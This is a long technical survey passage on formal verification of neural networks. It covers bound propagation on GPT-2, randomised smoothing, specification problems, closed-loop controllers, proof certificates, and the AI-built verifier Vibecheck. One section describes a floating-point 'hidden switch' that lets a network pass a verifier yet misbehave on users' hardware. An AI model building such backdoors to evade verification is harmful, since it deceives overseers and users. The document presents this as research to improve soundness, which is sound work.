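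Zhang and colleagues applied the method to two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Earlier researchers had found that these heads seemed to detect repeated words. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, and with ε = 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues certified that one head kept its focus in all 60. They could certify the other head in only one sentence.

Deeper layers are harder to verify because the zonotopes grow with every layer. Exact propagation becomes impractical after one layer, so Zhang and colleagues approximate all the layers before the one they study with a single linear function and add a margin for the error. A strict proof needs a guaranteed upper limit on that error. They have a formula for one, but their main results use an estimate from sampled inputs, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. On a small four-layer test model, the guaranteed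 limit was at least 75 times the sampled estimate. With a margin that large, many of the certificates would probably fail.

Zhang and colleagues describe all their certified results as sound, and a search over 450 combinations of input and ε found no counterexamples. The search is reassuring, but it is a test, and only the results with guaranteed error limits are proofs. The same qualification applies to the paper's claim that its certificates for the whole of GPT-2 small are the first at that size.

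On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of the cases and took about 45 minutes per input. An extensive search for violations suggested that up to 90.9% might be certifiable. The method keeps only 128 of 8,192 directions in which the input can change and combines the rest into one error term, which loosens the bounds.

The regions are also small. With ε between 0.001 and 0.002, the embeddings move only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest different token. Each region contains only the original sentence, so even a perfect proof would not cover a change to one word.

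Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use more realistic changes but verify less of the model. They replace words with synonyms and work on one layer of GPT-2 at a time. For each layer, they check whether a second network, trained to describe the layer's activity in terms of understandable features, reproduces that activity closely. An end-to-end guarantee would require the verifier to carry the set of possible sentences through all the earlier layers. Because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model, they instead run the changed sentences through GPT-2 and draw a region around the values that reach the layer. Their result holds for everything in that region, but they haven't proved that every input from the original set produces values inside it.

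In one study, replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21% of cases. Attempts to prove that GPT-2 always predicts the same word after such a replacement would often fail because the property is false.

Some open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download, now have about a trillion parameters, roughly 2,800 times as many as GPT-2 medium. At two bytes each, the weights alone would fill the memory of more than 80 of the graphics processors from VNN-COMP, at 2,000 GB in total. If the time for Zhang and colleagues' method grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, one input would take nearly three months on the same hardware. This estimate is probably optimistic, since larger models also have more layers, and errors in the bounds tend to build up from layer to layer.

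### Guarantees based on sampling

Sampling methods can handle much larger networks because they only need to run the network, without computing bounds inside it, but they give a weaker kind of guarantee.

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and takes a vote. If nearly all the copies get the same answer, a small change to the original image can't reverse the vote, because it barely changes which noisy copies are likely. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the answer stays the same for any change of length less than

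radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here p is a lower limit, above one half, on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer. Φ⁻¹ converts p into a number of standard deviations. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the inputs.

Suppose σ is 0.25, with colour values from 0 to 1, and all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer. Then p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.46, and the radius is about 0.62. For a small photograph with 3,072 inputs, this radius covers every image in which no colour value changes by more than about 2.8/255. For VGG-16's 150,528 inputs, it covers changes of only about 0.4/255 per value, because small changes to more inputs add up to a greater length. Running 100,000 copies instead of 1,000 raises the radius only to about 0.95.

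None of these figures depends on the number of parameters, which affects only how long each run takes. But the guarantee applies only to the result of the vote, so anyone relying on it has to run the network many times for every image. The noise usually makes the answers less accurate. There is also a small chance, 0.1% in this example, that the sample was misleading and the guarantee is wrong.

Conformal methods use random samples to predict how the network will behave on further random samples. Two tools in VNN-COMP 2026, NNV and its successor n2v, include such a method, which NNV's developers say scales better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. In the simplest version, the tool draws 999 random inputs from the region and records the smallest margin. The next random input is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so its margin has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being smaller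 than all the others. If the smallest recorded margin is positive, the network's answer to the next input is therefore very likely to be correct.

This is useful when the changes are random, such as sensor noise. It offers much less protection against an attacker, who looks for the worst input rather than a random one. If one in a million inputs in the region gives a wrong answer, 999 random samples will miss all of those inputs about 99.9% of the time, but an attacker may still find one.

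The VNN-COMP benchmark SoundnessBench shows how many existing counterexamples a search can miss. Its networks were trained to have counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, and SuperSimple, which relies on one standard attack, found none.

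## What would one prove about a large model?

Even a solver that could handle networks of any size would need a specification, and nobody knows how to write one for much of what people want from a large model. For example, the specification for a camera system that has to recognise pedestrians would have to define which of all possible arrays of pixel values show a pedestrian, and nobody can write that definition. Replacing the network with ordinary code would not help, because a proof about the code would need the same definition.

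A sorting routine is much easier to specify than a large model because "ascending order" has an exact meaning. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes that developers typically use machine learning when they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm. For perception and language, they often have no exact definition of a correct output either. A requirement that a chatbot never mislead anyone is even harder to specify, because even a true statement can mislead people who see it out of context.

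### What local robustness leaves out

Researchers therefore prove properties that they can write down, most often local robustness, which means that the network gives slightly altered copies of an image the same answer as the original. They can state this property without defining a pedestrian. But the original answer may be wrong, and a network that answers "lamp post" to everything is robust around every image.

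Requiring the true label instead solves this problem, but a person then has to label each image, and the proof still covers only that image and its close neighbours. When a pedestrian takes a step, many pixels change by far more than 8/255, the largest change allowed in the certified training results above, so a proof about one video frame rarely covers the next.

Ideally, the specification would cover exactly the inputs the network will receive in use. Researchers call this set the data manifold, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* points out that it usually has no precise mathematical definition. People approximate it with small regions around the training examples, of which there may be hundreds of millions. A new photograph will almost never fall inside any of these regions.

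Networks with more complicated outputs require further decisions. VNN-COMP's object-detection benchmark, for example, needed a rule for what counts as still detecting an object. Under the rule Ladner and colleagues give, at least one predicted box must identify the same object with enough confidence. A network can satisfy this rule while also reporting several objects that aren't there.

### Starting from what the system must do

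One can get a more useful specification by working backwards from what the whole system must do, as in the example of the car in a crosswind. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If it brakes as soon as a network estimates that an obstacle is 35 metres away, it stops in time provided the estimate is never more than 10 metres too high, which is an exact numerical requirement for the network.

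But the requirement has to hold for every image the camera could take at a given distance, and nobody can write down that set of images either. VNN-COMP's cGAN benchmark defines the set with a generator network, which takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network then estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the pair as one network with five inputs and checks that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12.

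Such a query can include changes to the scene that no small change to each pixel would produce. But the proof covers only images that the generator can make, so it doesn't cover fog if the generator never draws it. Counterexamples are also ambiguous, because the generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance and the second network may have correctly estimated the distance shown in the image.

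### From sentences to boxes

The safeNLP benchmark shows how much the property a solver proves can differ from the one people care about. It uses two small classifiers that could screen messages before they reach a larger language model. One classifier has to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, because EU law requires chatbots to answer that question honestly. The other deals with medical questions, where a chatbot's advice could cause harm.

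Ladner and colleagues describe how the benchmark's creators turned this into queries:

1. They took a sentence from the "positive" class, which a classifier has to recognise.
2. They produced variants meant to have the same meaning, by changing characters and words and by having a language model, Vicuna, rewrite whole sentences.
3. Sentence-BERT turned the original and its variants into vectors, which the benchmark represents as lists of 30 numbers.
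4. They drew the smallest box that contains all the variants' vectors, using the lowest and highest value of each number.
5. They asked whether the classifier gives the positive answer everywhere in the box.

Each classifier has only 128 hidden neurons. The two best tools settled every query within the 20-second limit, proving 418 properties and refuting 662, so a faster solver would add almost nothing for these queries.

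A successful proof covers every sentence whose vector falls inside the box, including the variants used to draw it, but not rewordings whose vectors fall outside. It also doesn't show that Sentence-BERT gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. If an unrelated sentence's vector falls inside the box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will get that sentence wrong.

The refuted properties are no easier to interpret. If vectors had only two numbers and three variants were at (0, 0), (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), the smallest box around them would be the whole unit square, including the corner (1, 0), which isn't close to any of the three. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and most of its volume may not correspond to any sentence. A counterexample can be any point in the box, so the 662 refuted properties don't show that the classifiers fail on 662 real messages.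 To find out whether they do, someone would have to search for sentences whose vectors match the counterexamples.

All 1,080 queries require the positive answer, so a classifier that gave it for every message would satisfy them all and be useless as a filter. The creators could add queries about negative sentences, but they would again have to decide which rewordings belong in each box. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* calls the underlying problem the embedding gap: the program as a whole processes objects such as sentences, while the network and its verifier process only vectors.

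### Properties that need several copies of a network

Some stronger properties don't depend on a particular starting example. One version of global robustness requires that any two inputs that are close together give similar outputs:

for all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε: |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ.

The people who write the specification choose ε and δ. For a classifier, they can't require the same answer for every pair of close inputs, because any network that gives two different answers has a boundary where its answer changes, and inputs on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily close. Confidence-based robustness avoids this problem by allowing the answer to change only where the network's confidence is low, but someone then has to choose the confidence threshold.

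A verifier must consider two inputs, x and x′, at once, so it works with two copies of the network. For an ACAS Xu network, dividing the range of each of the five input variables into ten pieces gives 10⁵ = 100,000 boxes for one copy and 10 billion for two. Requiring x and x′ to be close rules out most of these pairs. If ε is no larger than a piece, each piece can pair only with itself and its two neighbours, which leaves at most 100,000 × 3⁵ = 24.3 million pairs. That is still 243 times as many boxes as for one copy, and each takes longer to check because it involves both copies.

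Monotonicity also compares two inputs. For example, a network that estimates how many records a database search will return should not give a lower estimate when the search becomes broader. As with the duplicated neurons, bounding the two outputs separately is not enough. The verifier has to track which input is larger as it works through both copies of the network.

Comparing two networks may be the most practical option for a large language model. Companies often store a model's weights with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run, and they could ask for a proof that the compressed model always chooses the same next token as the original. This requirement is exact, and nobody has to define a good answer. But a compressed model that meets it may keep all of the original's faults, and the verifier has to handle two large models instead of one.

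Until recently, such queries were awkward to write because VNN-LIB 1.0 assumed a single network. People had to merge several networks into one file, so the solver couldn't share bounds between copies, and the merged file was not the one that people would run. *VNN-LIB 2.0* allows several networks in a query, each with several inputs and outputs. Users can declare that two networks are identical, or that they have the same structure with different weights, so that the solver can reuse results. VNN-COMP 2026 included 100 queries of these two kinds about ACAS Xu networks, with about 100 seconds for each, and α,β-CROWN settled them all. Comparisons are therefore feasible for networks with a few hundred neurons.

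The new standard also lets people refer to hidden neurons, so they could ask, for instance, whether a language model can ever produce a certain output while a particular internal feature is inactive. But the solver can't check whether that feature represents anything like honesty.

In VNN-LIB 2.0, every query still checks whether some input meets a list of conditions. Suppose someone wants to prove that in every traffic situation, at least one steering command is safe. A counterexample would be a situation in which all commands are unsafe, and the language has no way to write "all commands" inside a query. It also has no trigonometric functions, so in a benchmark about power grids, the proposers had to build the equations for the electrical flows into the network itself.

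### Properties that need a model of the physical world

A controller's output affects its next input, so a proof about a single decision may not show that the system stays safe. Closed-loop verification covers the controller and its surroundings together. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 such problems.

One of the problems is about cruise control. A car in front, travelling at about 32 metres per second, suddenly brakes at about 2 metres per second squared. Every 0.1 seconds, a network in the following car receives five numbers, including that car's speed and its distance from the car in front, and chooses an acceleration. Equations describe how both cars respond. The gap between the cars must always be at least 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. The tools have to prove this for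 the next five seconds and for all starting positions and speeds in a given range.

A tool follows the set of possible situations through 50 rounds, each consisting of a decision by the network and the resulting movement. Three tools proved the property in 0.5 to 3.2 seconds, and the fourth solved a slightly different version. The proof doesn't cover a car that brakes harder, as cars do in an emergency stop, or one that cuts in from another lane.

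Small errors can grow with each round. Suppose a controller returns −0.5x when the position is x, and the next position is the sum of the two, 0.5x. If x starts between −1 and 1, it is within 0.001 of zero after ten rounds. A verifier that treats the position and the controller's output as unrelated adds their ranges and gets −1.5 to 1.5 after one round. After ten rounds, its range is nearly −58 to 58. Practical tools track such connections but lose some of them.

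This makes problems with many rounds difficult. In one, a controller has to balance a pole on a cart for ten seconds, acting every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times. CORA was the only tool to prove the property, and it had to shrink the range of each of the four starting values to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the starting region. For a simulated drone with 12 variables, CORA took 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach, a relative of α,β-CROWN, took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove the property only for starting ranges 100 times narrower. None of the controllers in the 12 problems has more than a thousand neurons.

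The answer can also depend on details of the physical model. In a problem about a pendulum, three tools modeled the network as updating its command every 0.05 seconds and proved that the pendulum reaches the required range in time and stays there. The fourth, immrax, modeled the network as reacting continuously and found a starting position from which the same network fails.

Assumptions about people matter just as much. In another problem, networks advise a pilot on how to avoid a second aircraft, and the pilot chooses an acceleration from a range that fits the advice. For an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft stay far enough apart if the pilot always chooses the middle of the range, but the aircraft come too close if the pilot always makes the worst allowed choice.

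### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Some sceptics argue that a proof is always about a mathematical description, and that good descriptions are missing for the systems that matter most. They think this rules out strong guarantees against the most serious dangers from AI, at least in the near future. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain software faults in the Perseverance Mars lander, for example, but nobody proved that the lander would land safely.

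Suppose someone wants a proof that a machine for making DNA can't produce anything harmful. A complete specification would require predicting what a previously unknown virus does to a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one deliberately simple cell's life, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulator would need detailed measurements of a particular body to start from. The sceptics doubt that AI will soon remove these obstacles, since it helps much more with proofs than with finding the right equations or collecting the data.

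They also object on practical grounds that a user who receives a proof about a chatbot has no easy way to check that the model in the proof is the one answering over the internet.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes making the description of the world an explicit part of every guarantee. Its framework has three parts: a world model, which describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. People can then inspect and criticise the world model instead of relying on unstated assumptions.

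Defenders of such proposals reply that the sceptics demand far more than anyone needs. A useful proof about a DNA machine could show that the machine never makes any sequence on a list of known pathogens, or that nobody can operate it without the right credentials. Neither proof requires a simulated human body. The world model has to include everything that could happen, but it doesn't have to predict exactly what will.

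This reply works for narrow properties, but it gives up some of the original goal. A list of known pathogens doesn't protect against new ones. Including everything that could happen in the model may also make it impossible to prove anything. If other drivers might do anything, no car is provably safe, because another driver could always steer into it. Excluding such behaviour makes a proof possible, but only under the assumption that drivers never behave that way. A model can assign probabilities instead, but a guarantee that accidents are rare is then only as reliable as those probabilities.

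Recent results suggest that explicit world models work on a small scale and are improving slowly. Sasaki and colleagues used the same 12 problems in 2025 and 2026, and the four tools settled essentially the same cases both times. JuliaReach became much faster on several of them, and its time on one fell from 232 to 66 seconds. However, current tools can fail even with an excellent model of the world. None has yet solved a problem about docking a spacecraft, even though the equations of motion are simple and well understood. The obstacle is the safety rule, which sets a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the target.

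Tool developers sometimes simplify the physics to get a result. For a VNN-COMP benchmark on the stability of a drone controller, the α,β-CROWN team replaced the equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them. Two tools settled all 80 queries. A proof of stability for the original equations would also need a bound on how far the network can differ from them.

### Could AI write the specifications?

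AI systems can already draft parts of a specification. In safeNLP, a language model wrote some of the rewordings that define the boxes. If a rewording changed the meaning of the original sentence, the specification would require the wrong answer for that rewording, and running a solver would not reveal the error. A person can read the rewordings and remove the bad ones, but this takes longer as the number of sentences grows.

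Solvers and AI provers make some faults in specifications easier to find. An AI system could test a draft specification by looking for a useless network that satisfies it, such as the classifier that always outputs "positive". It could also use a solver to find inputs that the draft forbids and show them to people. AI provers found many faults in the CLEVER benchmark, which suggests that such tests would be worthwhile. But the benchmark's problems were small programming exercises, for which people could work out the right specification.

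People can't write down a rule for a perceptual category such as "pedestrian", but they can usually tell whether an image contains one, even when the image is at the edge of a proposed definition. An AI system could use many such judgements to improve its draft definition, but the result would probably be another learned classifier. A proof would then show only that two networks agree, and if both had learned from the same photographs, they might well make the same mistakes.

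The outputs of large language models are harder to judge, even one at a time. A reader can recognise a rude reply, but may need years of training to tell whether chemistry advice is dangerous, and experts may disagree about what counts as dangerous. An AI system could write a precise definition of dangerous advice, but someone would still have to decide whether to accept it, and the people best able to find its gaps may be those who want to exploit them.

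## Where does cheap AI labour help neural network verification?

People still have to decide what to prove about a network, and a solver still has to search for the proof. AI systems can do much of the work of writing solvers and giving people reason to trust their answers. Most of this work benefits many networks at once, but little of it shortens the search. Researchers have also trained models to guide the search, which saves computing time, by about half in an early experiment.

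### Certificates for "holds" answers

A bug or a rounding error can make a verifier report that a property holds when it doesn't. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes that proving the verifier correct is usually infeasible, because verifiers are complex programs written for speed. Instead, the verifier can produce a proof certificate, which a much simpler program checks.

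*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes certificates for Marabou, a verifier that combines linear programming with case splits. A certificate contains the tree of cases and a list of multipliers for each finished case. The two-neuron example shows what the multipliers do. Both neurons compute ReLU(x), with outputs a and b, and the property is that a − b is always below 0.4. A counterexample would have a − b − 0.4 ≥ 0. The verifier splits on the sign of the first neuron's input.

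If x ≥ 0, the first neuron passes x on unchanged, so x − a = 0. A ReLU's output is never less than its input, so b − x ≥ 0. Adding these facts to the assumption gives

(a − b − 0.4) + (x − a) + (b − x) = −0.4.

Each bracket on the left is zero or positive, so the sum can't be negative. This case therefore contains no counterexample. If x < 0, the first neuron outputs 0, so −a = 0, and b ≥ 0 as always:

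(a − b − 0.4) + (−a) + b = −0.4.

This is impossible too, so the property holds. The second neuron needs no split.

Every multiplier here is 1. In a real network, the solver has to find suitable multipliers, and those for inequalities must not be negative. The Farkas lemma guarantees that they exist whenever a set of linear equations and inequalities like these has no solution. The checker only has to multiply, add, and confirm that the variables cancel and leave a negative number. If a rounding error has led Marabou to a wrong "holds" answer, this check fails for at least one case and the user gets a warning.

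### A checker with its own proof

Marabou's original checker was an ordinary C++ program, so a bug or rounding error in it could still let a wrong certificate through. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues replaced it with one they could prove correct. They wrote it in Imandra, a proof assistant for writing programs, running them and proving theorems about them. Imandra calculates with exact numbers, so the new checker makes no rounding errors.

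The main theorem states that if the checker accepts a certificate, the query has no counterexample. The proof has three steps:

1. A counterexample inside a finished case would make every equation zero and every inequality zero or positive. The sum could then not be negative, so a case that passes the check contains no counterexample.
2. A ReLU's input is either at most zero or at least zero, so any counterexample must fall into at least one of the two cases of a split. The checker also confirms that each split concerns a ReLU that is really part of the query.
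3. By induction, these two facts carry over from the finished cases to the whole tree.

The first step took nearly 200 lines, including its lemmas. The researchers supplied lemmas and hints, and Imandra filled in much of the rest. This is ordinary proof engineering for a short program, so current AI provers could probably do most of it. But the proof is only needed once, since the theorem covers every certificate for every ReLU network. Automating it would save a few specialists some work but would not make any particular query easier.

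The theorem also starts from the equations and bounds that the checker receives. If a conversion program translates the network incorrectly, the checker will correctly certify a property of the wrong network.

### How large the certificates are

Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on two sets of queries, one about a network that predicts vehicle collisions and one about a robot controller. The times are averages per query.

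| Network | ReLUs | Finding the proof | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision prediction | 137 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot controller | 32 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted all 456 certificates. The proven checker took nearly five times as long as Marabou had taken to find the proofs, and hundreds or thousands of times as long as the C++ checker. The test left out certificates of 5 MB or more, which excluded 17 of 293 for the first network and 33 of 213 for the second. So even a network with 32 ReLUs can need a certificate that large. The researchers had to switch off some of Marabou's optimisations because the Farkas lemma alone does not justify them.

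Certificates get this large partly because verifiers record many intermediate results. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes ways to shrink finished certificates. Its best method made them 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%.

This helps with small networks, but the certificate still has to cover the whole tree of cases. The proof that a drone controller is stable, described earlier, needed 1.1 billion cases. At one kilobyte per case, a certificate would take up about 1.1 terabytes, and an 82% reduction would still leave about 200 gigabytes. An AI prover could translate the certificate into Lean, but Lean would then have to check an equally long proof.

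Cheap proof writing could still make checking faster. Desmartin and colleagues suspect that their checker is slow partly because it stores numbers in simple lists, which are easy to reason about but slow to use. Someone could write a faster version and have an AI prover show that it accepts exactly the same certificates. If the new version ran nearly as fast as the C++ program, people would get the stronger guarantee with almost no extra computing time.

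VNN-COMP does not yet require proof certificates, but Ladner and colleagues name requiring them as a longer-term goal. The developers of NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, have published work on generating and checking these certificates.

### Does the proof describe the right network?

Developers usually train a network in a programming framework such as PyTorch, export it to a file and give the file to a verifier. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) explains how the network can change along the way. Some export tools record only the operations that ran on one example input, so they can miss a branch that another input would take. The framework and the verifier may also treat the edges of an image differently. The verifier's proof can then be valid but apply to a slightly different network from the one people use.

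TorchLean is a framework for defining networks inside Lean. People can run and train a network there, compute bounds for it and prove theorems about it, all from the same definition. The definition includes the shape of every list or grid of numbers, so Lean rejects a network whose layers don't fit together. Outside solvers, including those in the CROWN family, can still do the expensive search. They return a certificate, and Lean checks it against the definition. (Two members of the α,β-CROWN team are among TorchLean's authors.)

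TorchLean goes further than Vehicle, the tool described earlier that lets a proof assistant use a solver's answer, because it checks the solver's evidence. Vehicle confirms that the answer belongs to the right network but otherwise trusts the solver.

A framework like this needs many small proofs, because every operation needs an exact definition and a proof that the rules for bounding it are valid. One such rule is the upper line of the triangle relaxation. For an input x between l < 0 and u > 0, it says that

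ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

If x ≤ 0, the left side is 0, and the right side can't be negative because x ≥ l. If x > 0, the left side is x, and the inequality simplifies to x ≤ u, which we assumed. Once Lean has checked this proof, the rule can be used for every ReLU in every network. The rules for attention are more complicated, and developers keep inventing new operations, so AI provers could save researchers a lot of time.

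Proofs in Lean still don't cover the whole system. TorchLean can use fast GPU code, but George and colleagues treat that code as an outside component and have not verified it.

### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

Even when the verifier and the user have exactly the same network, their arithmetic may differ. Most verifiers analyse networks using real numbers, while computers round after almost every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives an example with the SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), a common substitute for sigmoid functions that takes less computing. For real numbers, the function never decreases. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003. A real-number proof that the function never decreases therefore doesn't hold for the program.

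An error in the eighth decimal place is usually harmless, but someone can design a network to amplify it. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) shows how, using the numbers 2⁵³, 1 and 1. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the next representable number after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2, and 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. Adding the ones to 2⁵³ one at a time therefore gives 2⁵³, while adding them together first gives 2⁵³ + 2.

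A network that then subtracts 2⁵³ gets 0 or 2, depending on the order of addition. Graphics processors and ordinary processors often add numbers in different orders, so an attacker can use this difference as a hidden switch that makes the network behave well on the verifier's computer and misbehave on the user's.

The usual precaution, rounding every interval outwards, does not always catch this. If the verifier adds the ones first, no rounding occurs, and its interval contains only 2⁵³ + 2. The user's computer adds in a different order and gets 2⁵³, which lies outside the interval.

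In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with switches of this kind that react to the order or precision of the arithmetic. They tested several well-known verifiers, and all were vulnerable. They also argue that guaranteeing what the deployed network does takes much more computation than bounding the exact formula. Szász has since described a new verifier designed to bound these errors for any order of addition, but as of February 2026 the team was still preparing it for publication.

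The problem is probably much smaller for networks that nobody has tampered with. The study that gave the SoftSign example also translated some VNN-COMP networks into C. Verifiers had refuted 208 properties of these networks, and for 206 of those properties, at least one of the original counterexamples still worked on the C code. This is only indirect evidence about proofs, since a "holds" answer could fail at an input that nobody has tried.

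A verifier can protect against ordinary rounding by requiring a larger margin. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 products whose absolute values total 10. In 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error is at most about 0.0006, whatever the order. The verifier can widen the neuron's range by this allowance and continue to the next layer. If the final margin is still positive, the property holds for every order of addition. A network with weights around 2⁵³ would need an enormous allowance, so the proof would correctly fail. But the allowance is valid only if the program adds up products. Some libraries compute convolutions by other methods, which round differently and need their own error bounds.

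Another approach is to verify the network's code directly, including its rounding. NeuroCodeBench 2.0, the benchmark from the same work as the SoftSign example, contains 912 such problems, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The right answer to most of them is known in advance, for example because every possible input was tried or the network was built around a known answer. Eight automatic software verifiers gave the correct answer to 11% of the problems on average and a wrong answer to 3%, so about one in five of the answers they gave was wrong. Giving the verifiers the code of the mathematical functions that the networks use made little difference.

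AI provers could help more than these automatic tools, because the code for a layer is short and does the same thing whatever the weights are. An AI prover could show once that the code always stays within a stated error of the formula, which is ordinary software verification. A neural network verifier would then prove the property for the formula with enough margin to cover the error. That step still requires a solver to search, and the wider margin makes some queries harder or impossible to prove.

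### An AI-written verifier

Cheap AI labour has already changed how people build verifiers. α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2026, builds on a series of papers that began with CROWN in 2018. The runner-up, Vibecheck, took two months. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that they told an AI system what they wanted instead of writing the code themselves.

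Bak, Wehbe and a colleague also entered an updated version of nnenum, a verifier Bak had published in 2021. The table compares four entrants in the regular track.

| Tool | Place | Score | Proved | Refuted | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| nnenum | 11 | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |

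(The last column includes counterexamples that a tool claimed to have found but did not supply.)

In total, Vibecheck settled 56 fewer queries than α,β-CROWN and 429 more than PyRAT. The comparison with nnenum is less fair, because nnenum ran without a graphics processor and took part in only about half as many benchmarks. Still, two people with an AI system built a tool that outperformed some that specialist teams had developed for years.

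Vibecheck mostly uses familiar methods: bound propagation, zonotopes, α-CROWN-style slopes and mixed-integer programming. Wehbe and Bak describe only its branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors as "maybe new". So the AI system mainly reduced the work of turning published ideas into a fast program. Vibecheck has much the same limits as the tools whose methods it uses, and it settled slightly fewer of the difficult certified-training queries than α,β-CROWN.

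Vibecheck might do worse outside the competition. Many of the benchmarks come from earlier years, so developers can run their tool on them, see which queries fail and improve it. This gives a programming agent quick feedback, much as Lean does for an AI prover. The organisers hope to reduce this kind of tuning in future editions. Bak is also one of the organisers and helped propose three of the 24 benchmarks, so he knew the field's test problems unusually well, though the scoring is automatic and the same for everyone.

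Vibecheck's lack of incorrect results is encouraging but weak evidence that its code is correct. For most of its 1,947 "holds" answers, the organisers could have noticed a mistake only if another tool had found a counterexample. People who did not write the code are also less likely to know where it might go wrong. If Vibecheck produced certificates that a proven checker accepted, they could trust its answers without trusting or even reading its code, just as they can trust an AI-written proof that Lean has accepted. AI programming therefore makes proven checkers more valuable.

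Cheaper tools could also let people verify more kinds of networks. A team with an unusual type of network could have an AI system add the missing operations within days instead of waiting for the developers of an established verifier. Researchers could also test many more ideas, because they would not need months to build a fast version of each.

### Learning where to split

A verifier that uses branch and bound has to choose which neuron to split next, and a poor choice can greatly increase the number of cases it has to check. For example, a network might have one pair of duplicated neurons, as above, and 20 other unstable neurons that barely affect the property. If the verifier splits one of the pair first, it finishes after two cases. If it splits the other 20 first, it has to settle the pair separately in each of their 2²⁰ combinations, which makes about two million cases.

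Strong branching is a good but slow way to choose a split. The verifier tries each split, computes bounds for both resulting cases and picks the split that improves the bounds most. With 1,000 undecided neurons, it computes 2,000 bounds before choosing one split.

Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, trained a model to imitate these choices without all the trial calculations. The model is a graph neural network that takes the network being verified as input and treats its neurons as connected points. It roughly halved both the number of branches and the verification time compared with the best hand-designed rule then available. Developers could train it on small networks, where proofs are quick, and it worked about as well on large ones.

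Hand-designed rules have improved since then, so a learned rule would not necessarily halve the time of a current verifier. According to *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, the standard rule in recent work is Filtered Smart Branching, which narrows down the candidates and then tests only the most promising. The paper's own method also simulates what happens several splits later, which made α,β-CROWN 15% to 24% faster on proofs that needed branch and bound, without any learning.

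Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Their method starts from demonstrations of good choices and then improves through its own experience. It is meant for cases where people have many related questions about the same network, and Swisa and Katz report a substantial reduction in average verification time compared with modern rules. (The NeuralSAT team also has a paper on verification with reinforcement learning, accepted for NeurIPS 2026.)

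This saves time overall only if the user runs enough queries. If training the model takes ten hours and saves 30 seconds per query, the user needs 1,200 queries to recover the training time. That is realistic for someone who checks robustness around thousands of images, but not for someone with a dozen questions about a controller. If the network changes, the model may need more training.

Learned rules are safe to use because the verifier always checks both cases of a split. A bad choice wastes time, but it can't make the verifier prove a false property. A model can also safely suggest slopes for the lower lines of unstable neurons, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

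But no choice of splits can make up for a relaxation that is too loose. In the earlier example with k pairs of duplicated neurons, even an ideal splitting rule would need 2ᵏ cases.

### Inventing better bounds

For those pairs, the single inequality a ≤ b saves far more time than any better order. AI provers could help to prove more general inequalities, such as

ReLU(p) − ReLU(q) ≤ ReLU(p − q).

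The proof is short. If p ≤ 0, the left side is at most 0 and the right side is at least 0. If p > 0, the left side is p − ReLU(q). This is at most p − q because ReLU(q) ≥ q, and p − q is at most ReLU(p − q). The result holds for any two neurons in any network, and an AI prover should easily write the proof in Lean. For a duplicated pair, p equals q, and the inequality reduces to a ≤ b.

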